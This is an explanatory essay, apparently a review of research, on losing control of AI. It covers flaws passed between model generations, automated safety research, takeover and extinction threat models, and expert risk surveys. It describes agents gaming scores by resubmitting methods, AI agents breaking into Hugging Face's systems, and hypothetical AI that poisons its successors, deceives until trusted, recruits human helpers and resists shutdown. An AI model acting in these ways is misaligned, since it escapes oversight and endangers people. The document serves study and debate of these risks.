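A flaw could pass from one model to the next in several ways, because AI systems already help produce the examples, grades and tests that shape new models. An AI grader that is slightly too lenient about concealed mistakes will reward a new model for concealing them. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to invent the measures of alignment too, and a flaw in a measure would affect all later research that relies on it. Flaws could spread in these ways without bad intent, but Chan and colleagues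 also consider a misaligned system that deliberately "poisons" the development of its successors.

Small losses can add up. Suppose that each generation of models keeps some intended trait, such as admitting mistakes, with a probability of 99%, and that nothing ever restores the trait once it is lost. Out of many lineages, meaning lines of models in which each builds the next, the share that still have the trait after 50 generations is

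0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured such a probability, and a real trait would weaken gradually rather than vanish all at once. At one generation every three months, 50 generations would take 12.5 years, or less if AI progress sped up.

Correction changes the result a great deal. Suppose that in every generation, developers have a 10% chance of noticing that a lineage has lost the trait and restoring it. The share of lineages with the trait, s, then settles at the level where losses and repairs balance:

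0.01 × s = 0.10 × (1 − s), so s ≈ 0.91.

So even checks that succeed only one time in ten keep the trait in about 91% of lineages, for as long as the checking continues. If they succeed half the time, the share rises to 98%.

However, this assumes that the checks could find every loss. Whether they always miss some kind of loss matters more than how often they succeed. If one loss in five is of a kind that every checker overlooks, perhaps because the checkers are earlier models with the same flaw, about 10% of lineages will have suffered such a loss by the 50th generation, and that share will keep growing.

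Anthropic doesn't say how likely the bad outcome is. It also considers a better one, in which the models are aligned and capable enough to solve problems that people haven't, or wise enough to stop development if they can't solve them. It adds that people may be unable to build the tools to tell which outcome they are heading towards.

### The cost of stopping

In principle, a developer with doubts about the process can stop it, as OpenAI did with part of its training after the Hugging Face incident. But the more a company relies on automated research, the more progress it loses by stopping. If AI made research ten times as fast, the company would lose as much progress in a two-week pause as it would have lost in a 20-week pause before.

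The staff would also struggle to go back to doing the work themselves, because much of the code would be unfamiliar and they would be out of practice. Some of the agents they switched off might review code and monitor the other agents, in which case the company would lose part of its oversight along with its research.

Pachocki gives two further reasons a company might carry on. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. He doesn't treat either reason as decisive, and warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

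Under these conditions, people might keep all their formal authority. A manager would still approve every training run and release. But in practice, the manager could either accept a recommendation that nobody on staff can properly check, or refuse it at great expense without being able to explain why.

### Keeping the decisions that matter

On one view, people could keep control of AI development without reading most of the work, as long as they made the few decisions that matter most, such as what to train a model to do, what access to give it and whether to release it. A company could automate nearly everything else. Similarly, the head of a hospital decides what the hospital does without checking every prescription, and may not know enough medicine to check them.

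Anthropic's second scenario is much like this. AI does most of the development, while people set the direction, judge the results and work with AI to build ways of verifying its output. The company thinks its own evidence currently points to this scenario.

People may also have more time than the companies' plans suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

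The hospital works, however, because its head has several independent sources of information. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and inspectors have different training and different interests, and some of them will speak up when a colleague is dangerous. A research lab of agents that all run on one model has much less of this independence. People can keep the important decisions only if they keep a way of learning the truth that doesn't depend on the systems they are deciding about.

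### Safety research by AI

If AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research, checks on AI systems might improve as fast as the systems themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that this could work for some problems.

The study covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small, freely available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and kept going for up to 48 hours.

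As in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, a method's score was the share of a gap it closed, here the gap between the model's original performance and perfection. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing the behaviour in only one kind of test. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%, while closing 90% of one and none of the other would score zero. For all ten failures, the top methods also improved the models on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

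For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. Starting from a human idea made no difference to the agents' results.

The agents had an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better.

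The agents sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became one of the paper's reported successes. But 2.4% may be too low, because Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, also confirmed which cases counted as cheating. The agents' ideas were also often alike. On sycophancy, 98% of the hundreds of methods they tried used the same basic approach.

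Flaws may not always accumulate over generations, because an older model can remove faults from a stronger successor as well as pass them on, at least when the faults are known. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours of work by Sonnet 5, using only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on this same kind of audit, so the 65% score probably overstates its success.

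This again depended on people choosing the problems and tests. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempted fix slow to test. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

### Can AI tell good safety research from bad?

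Automating the rest of the field would require AI systems that can judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability with pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test includes only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

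Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the test's labels 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models at other agent tasks.

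Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. The test may also understate how well both the researchers and Fable 5 can judge proposals. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

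The researchers' judgments were not a very firm standard either. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterward when they felt strongly confident. Picking pairs with a wide gap in scores raised it further. Experts evidently find this hard too, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect of a fuzzy task.

As long as models judge proposals this poorly, people have a practical reason to stay in charge of research priorities. That may change, since Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Even a model that matched the researchers would only have shown that it shares their preferences, including any mistaken ones. A developer couldn't tell from its score whether the research it picked would make the next system safer.

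## Would losing control end in catastrophe?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's private systems, but the company locked them out within days. The last premise of the argument about losing control concerns what happens when people can't contain an accident like this, and it needs its own defence. AI systems that people can't correct might kill everyone, or they might leave people alive, and even comfortable, but with no say in what happens next.

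In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse that leaves survivors who can never rebuild a viable civilisation, and disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term future, though people may still live well. They stress that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many different places and adapt, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone.

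Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish disempowerment from extinction. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity before the end of the century, and he gives extinction as an example of disempowerment. Extinction would end human influence, but an argument that people will lose their influence doesn't show that they will die.

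### Three kinds of powerlessness

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, divides disempowerment further into three kinds. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach's power over the players, by contrast, is legitimate because they consent to it and it benefits them. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

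Any one of these can happen without the others. In the future Samuel Butler described, machines keep people as people keep horses, so people would be dominated but regularly fed. Bales imagines people keeping control of the Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. People would not take orders or go hungry, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation does. Bales leaves open whether that would be bad.

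Bales points out that one party's gain in power must be another's loss only when it is power over others. The power to do things can grow for everyone. A researcher who cures cancer can do more as a result, and so can the patients. The argument from instrumental goals concerns the power to do things, so it needs an extra step to show that people would lose power if AI systems gained it.

Bales offers two such steps. The first is that AI systems might try to control people, either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. The second is that they might take resources that people need. How far they would go depends on their goals. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute would have little use for the world's farmland, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, might always have a use for more resources. Bales thinks it is an open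 question whether AI systems will have such open-ended goals.

### Taking power against resistance

To take over by force, AI systems would need things that people now control, including computers, electricity, money and access to important systems such as banks, factories or weapons. People might grant them that access, or the AI systems might steal it. Until robots can do all physical work, AI systems would also need human helpers, whether paid, deceived or willing. Meanwhile, they would have to keep people from switching them off.

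People might hand over much of this in advance. Bales notes that AI systems already trade stocks and operate military drones, and could one day outnumber people. But outnumbering people would help the systems only if they could coordinate.

Domination also requires AI to be in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". The systems must be strong enough to control people, but not so strong that human labour is worthless to them and human resistance is no threat, because then they would have no reason to dominate anyone. AI might pass through the zone as it improves, or the zone might not exist. A system beyond it could still harm people by taking their land and energy.

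Force is risky too, because people would fight back using the AI systems they still controlled. Even if those systems were less capable than the attacker, they might reduce its advantage. If no single system was far ahead of the rest, people could ally with some against others. This is one of the better reasons to think a takeover attempt could fail.

But people would have to know which systems were on their side, which is the same problem the eight-year-old heir faces in choosing a manager. Bales also considers the possibility that AI systems with modest goals might agree to seize control together and share the gains. The agents at Hugging Face readily cooperated, but nearly all of them ran on one model. Defenders built by a different company might have behaved differently, though nobody has tested this at such a scale.

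### From ability to power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they dispute that greater capability leads to power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think people can prevent capable systems from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe, because institutions decide what to let AI do, and they change slowly.

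Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electric motors barely affected productivity, because factories had to be redesigned around them. The essay also cites a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In medicine, caution slows adoption further. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

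On this view, nobody would give a dangerously literal machine much power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also list many ways to control AI without approving its every action. Operators can give a system only the access it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers like those that stock exchanges adopted after automated trading contributed to a crash in 2010. AI can also help defenders find a network's weaknesses before an attacker does.

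They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. The description is fair, but a risk that is speculative in this sense could still turn out to be high.

The essay describes hospitals better than it describes AI companies. Within five months, Anthropic handed about a quarter of its research and development to lightly supervised AI. The agents at Hugging Face got access that no institution had decided to give them. A trial period also catches a clumsy system more easily than one that behaves well until people trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect their own models. So far, though,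 developers understand only part of what they see.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, a large omission because armed forces have weapons and rivals. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The post warns that AI may be very different from normal technology, which makes work on governance and alignment urgent.

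### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which helped to develop American nuclear strategy. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how AI could cause human extinction, and describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

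Nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, they could not hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but one that would be difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could make the planet uninhabitable if it had several hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases made and no one stopped it. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide.

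Vermeer concludes that to cause human extinction, AI would need to have that objective, control the relevant physical systems, hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and keep going after society collapsed. He adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

The best-known argument for the opposite view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. MIRI states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Yudkowsky and Soares think such a system would very probably have the wrong goals. They argue that even if it didn't hate people, it would use the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect.

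They also expect the AI to be far more capable than its opponents. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Vermeer's first requirement is unnecessary. People have driven many species extinct without meaning to. RAND also examined only known dangers, and three researchers can't list everything a far more capable mind might invent.

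However, the side-effect route is demanding too, because an industry large enough to make the planet uninhabitable needs mines, power stations and factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Speed at Go is weak evidence of how quickly anyone can build them. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligence would find a faster way, but nobody can describe the inventions this would require, so the claim can't be checked. A critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, makes a similar complaint in its title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

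Bales accepts that the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if one assumes, as Yudkowsky does, that AI systems will be radically superior, have limitless goals and pursue power without bound. But Bales considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative and the question unsettled. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who has funded AI safety work, contrasts MIRI's "moral clarity" with the uncertainty and confusion that he and most others in the field feel.

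### Handing power over

People could also lose control without any attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't function without human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. AI could remove this need for people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

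Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI does the work, people will lose that income unless government payments or returns from owning shares replace it.

People might still become richer. Suppose they start with all of the economy's income, and their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They end up with 2% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people in a booming economy can't afford necessities. The early signs might be misleading, because in one model Kulveit and colleagues show, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation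 is complete.

In culture, people are protected because ideas need human hosts. An ideology that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. That protection weakens if AI systems can create, spread and respond to ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because models could easily reproduce it.

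States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and rulers who mistreat them risk strikes, disobedience or a coup. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, but an automated police force would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to "rentier states", which are funded by oil and similar income and are often less accountable to their citizens.

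The comparison has exceptions. Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such wealth. But it also still depends on its people to work and pay taxes.

These systems might not keep one another in check. If governments taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and so become wealthier still.

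Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to favor well-controlled AI, because they think badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They also think that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite, that firms with strict human oversight will lose to firms without it. Both could be right, but about different mistakes. Customers notice when an AI system crashes cars and stop buying it, but there is no obvious market penalty for a system that runs a profitable company in a direction nobody chose. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that if a person has to approve every AI decision, either the person will end up approving decisions without really checking them or the system will lose out to a less safe competitor.

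It is difficult to tell how far this has gone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) attempts to measure disempowerment in people's conversations with AI assistants. It counts people as disempowered if they lose something they need to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Using AI, or losing a skill to it, isn't enough by itself. For privacy reasons, the researchers could analyse only single conversations, which might reveal a chatbot pressing its opinions on someone, but not a ministry that people no longer control. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking society-wide measures instead, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

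Their case for disempowerment is stronger than their case that it would end in extinction. They argue that extinction could follow because the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and people need a substantial part of the world's resources to flourish, so people might end up unable even to feed themselves. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who describes industries automating until they can sustain an economy without people, who then die from pollution, war or a lack of resources. That is possible, but it takes many more steps than a loss of influence.

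### Would AI trade with people?

Countries often get more from their neighbours by trading than by invading, and Bales thinks AI systems might also conclude that trade is the better option. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 50 reports or make 100 designs, while a person can write two reports or make one design. To write one report, the system gives up two designs, but the person gives up only half a design. If the system trades the person one design for each report, both gain.

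But the system could write the person's two reports itself in 2.4 minutes, so it would never pay more for an hour of human work than 2.4 minutes of its own time is worth. If the land and energy that support a person for each hour of work could run the system for more than 2.4 minutes, it would gain more by using them itself. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade but not a living wage. It also assumes that each side keeps what it owns, and people couldn't be sure of that after losing control.

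*On comparative advantage and AGI* uses horses to illustrate the point about wages. People still keep some for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful because people, unlike horses, can specialise and trade with AI systems, though it accepts that this makes good wages plausible rather than certain. A reader commenting on *Four futures for cognitive labor* doubts even that, and expects the AI side to spend its resources on building more AI instead of feeding people.

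Trade is therefore most likely to protect people while AI systems are still bad at some things, or while people own the systems.

### Would a failed attempt serve as a warning?

If the first attempt at a takeover failed, people might learn from it. *Preparing for a warning shot* observes that governments usually react to events. A visible failure would let campaigners ask governments to respond to an actual event rather than a possible one. The essay adds that governments could still draw the wrong conclusions.

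The writer Gwern is more doubtful and argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An event that one person takes as a warning can look to another like a minor bug to fix before moving on. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without working out that mercury was poisoning them. They think there are already plenty of warning signs, and that clearer ones would help most if people prepared for them first.

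The response to the July 2026 break-in supports both sides. OpenAI paused part of its training, then resumed it. A more serious attempt would presumably get a stronger response. But the systems most likely to try to take control and fail are weak or reckless ones, and beating them might persuade people that AI is easy to beat. A more capable system might wait until it expected to win. Gradual disempowerment might never produce an event dramatic enough to count as a warning.

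### What people could undo

People can recover from a contained accident, even if they can't undo all of the damage, but not from extinction. Whether they could recover from an outcome between the two depends largely on whether the AI systems still need people.

Workers and soldiers have brought down governments by refusing to cooperate. They could do the same to AI systems that relied on people to repair power lines or make chips, if enough of them acted together. Once machines could do all of that work themselves, refusing to cooperate would achieve nothing, and domination or disenfranchisement would last until the systems ended it.

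A collapse might be reversible if AI systems collapsed too. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that a recovered civilisation need not resemble today's. But if the systems that caused the collapse were still running, the survivors could rebuild only what those systems allowed.

Gradual disempowerment is the easiest of these losses to reverse early on, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene. A government that automated its tax office last year can rehire the inspectors. After 40 years, it would have to train new inspectors without the help of anyone who had done the job, and persuade voters to pay for a slower service in the meantime.

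## How likely do experts think it is, and why do they disagree?

Nobody can measure the chance that people will lose control of AI catastrophically, because it has never happened. An estimate such as 5% expresses how confident someone is that it will, and most people who give one don't explain how they reached it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out every step behind his estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

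### Six premises, multiplied

Carlsmith asks how likely advanced AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The systems he considers outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He splits the question into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

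The company Good Judgment later put the same premises to its superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
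| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
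| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's own result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Changing one premise changes the result in proportion. If Carlsmith doubled his 40% for the difficulty of alignment, the result would double to about 10%, and if he halved it, the result would fall to 2.6%. Raising the last premise from 95% to 100% would add only about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks today's AI agents already show that people can and will build such systems could set both of those premises to 100%, which would raise the result to 9.9%.

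When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he is thinking about.

### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying works only if each estimate really does assume that the earlier premises are true, and people find that hard to imagine. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is hard to control or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Any one premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But the premises tend to be true or false together, so the correct figure is

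½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365,

or nearly three times as high.

People also hesitate to call anything 99% likely, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. Three premises at 90% each multiply to 73%, and ten multiply to 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to guard against it by restating his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was already used to thinking about the six-premise version.

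The superforecasters provide a better check. Their answers for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked them directly for the chance that all six are true, they said 1%. Some of this fivefold gap may be an artefact of multiplying the median answers to each premise, which can give a different result from the one a typical forecaster would get by multiplying their own answers.

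A chain of premises also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, and much of the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe would fall outside his premises. Suppose, for illustration, that his route has a 5% chance, a gradual handover 3% and a dictator's misuse of AI 2%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 9.7%. It would be lower if the same conditions tended to produce all three.

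### Where the superforecasters part from Carlsmith

The superforecasters think the first half of Carlsmith's argument is more likely to be true than he does. Their answers imply a 42% chance, compared with his 21%, that people can build these systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to make. If all that is true, Carlsmith thinks there is a 26% chance that humanity is permanently disempowered, while the superforecasters' answers imply about 1%. They expect people to prevent most very costly failures and contain nearly all the rest.

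Carlsmith also expects warnings and corrections, but he is pessimistic about international cooperation and thinks the less careful developers will put pressure on everyone else. He lowered his estimate only somewhat after seeing the superforecasters' answers, partly because he hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive. He also thinks their 40% for the final premise is largely a judgement about ethics, where a good forecasting record is little help.

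### What the surveys found

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading AI venues. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority of much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

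The question set no date and didn't mention loss of control, so it also covers events such as a plague that terrorists design with AI. Wording can matter a great deal. When the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics underestimate how robust its method is.

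For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. In 88% of answers, the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk thinks they are probably echoing their training data, including published polls, so their agreement is not much evidence about the risk.

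Newer surveys of people ask more precise questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that a standing panel gave in May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

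| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow scenario already looks unlikely, given how much work Anthropic now leaves to lightly supervised AI. But the question counts deaths, so it leaves out futures in which people survive without any power. Experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

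A study of 272 experts seems far more alarming. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed them in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous reasoning. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions.

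The word "catastrophic" probably explains most of the difference. Here it could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so a similarly costly storm would qualify. The category also includes deliberate misuse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

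### Specialists and trained forecasters

The 2022 tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Hadshar and the organisers report that the experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

But superforecasters aren't generally more relaxed about AI. In the 2026 panel, they gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts said 62% and the public 35%. As with Carlsmith's premises, superforecasters doubt that a serious accident would escalate until humans lost control.

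Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the track records of the superforecasters and experts on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

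Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and this time the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The real price was $7.50. So the experts may expect technology to advance faster, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought AI was.

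A tournament participant who commented on Carlsmith's post said his group had hardly argued, but more discussion didn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive attempt, in which 22 people spent 25 to 100 hours each on the question. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's case well, but the two sides converged very little.

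### Inside the companies and outside them

Surveys give little insight into why AI researchers hold their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to talk about automated AI research and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked for frontier developers, four had previously worked for one, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

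Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make every other danger worse, or far outpace governments and human understanding. But 16 also raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so some evidently worry about automated research without being convinced that such growth will follow.

Most company researchers saw a clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes the field, because even experts can't reliably recognise one in advance.

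Experts' views differ partly because of what they have seen. A company researcher recalled earlier arguments about what AI couldn't do that had "just turned out to be false". Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. If they do, academics will be judging the technology by older models than the ones researchers in industry can see.

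We can't infer from these interviews what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had never thought much about these subjects were unlikely to be invited.

### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points on which the two sides disagree. They used AI models to extract conclusions and supporting premises from what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then compared the arguments in pairs to find disagreements that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

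| Kind of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 39% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% |

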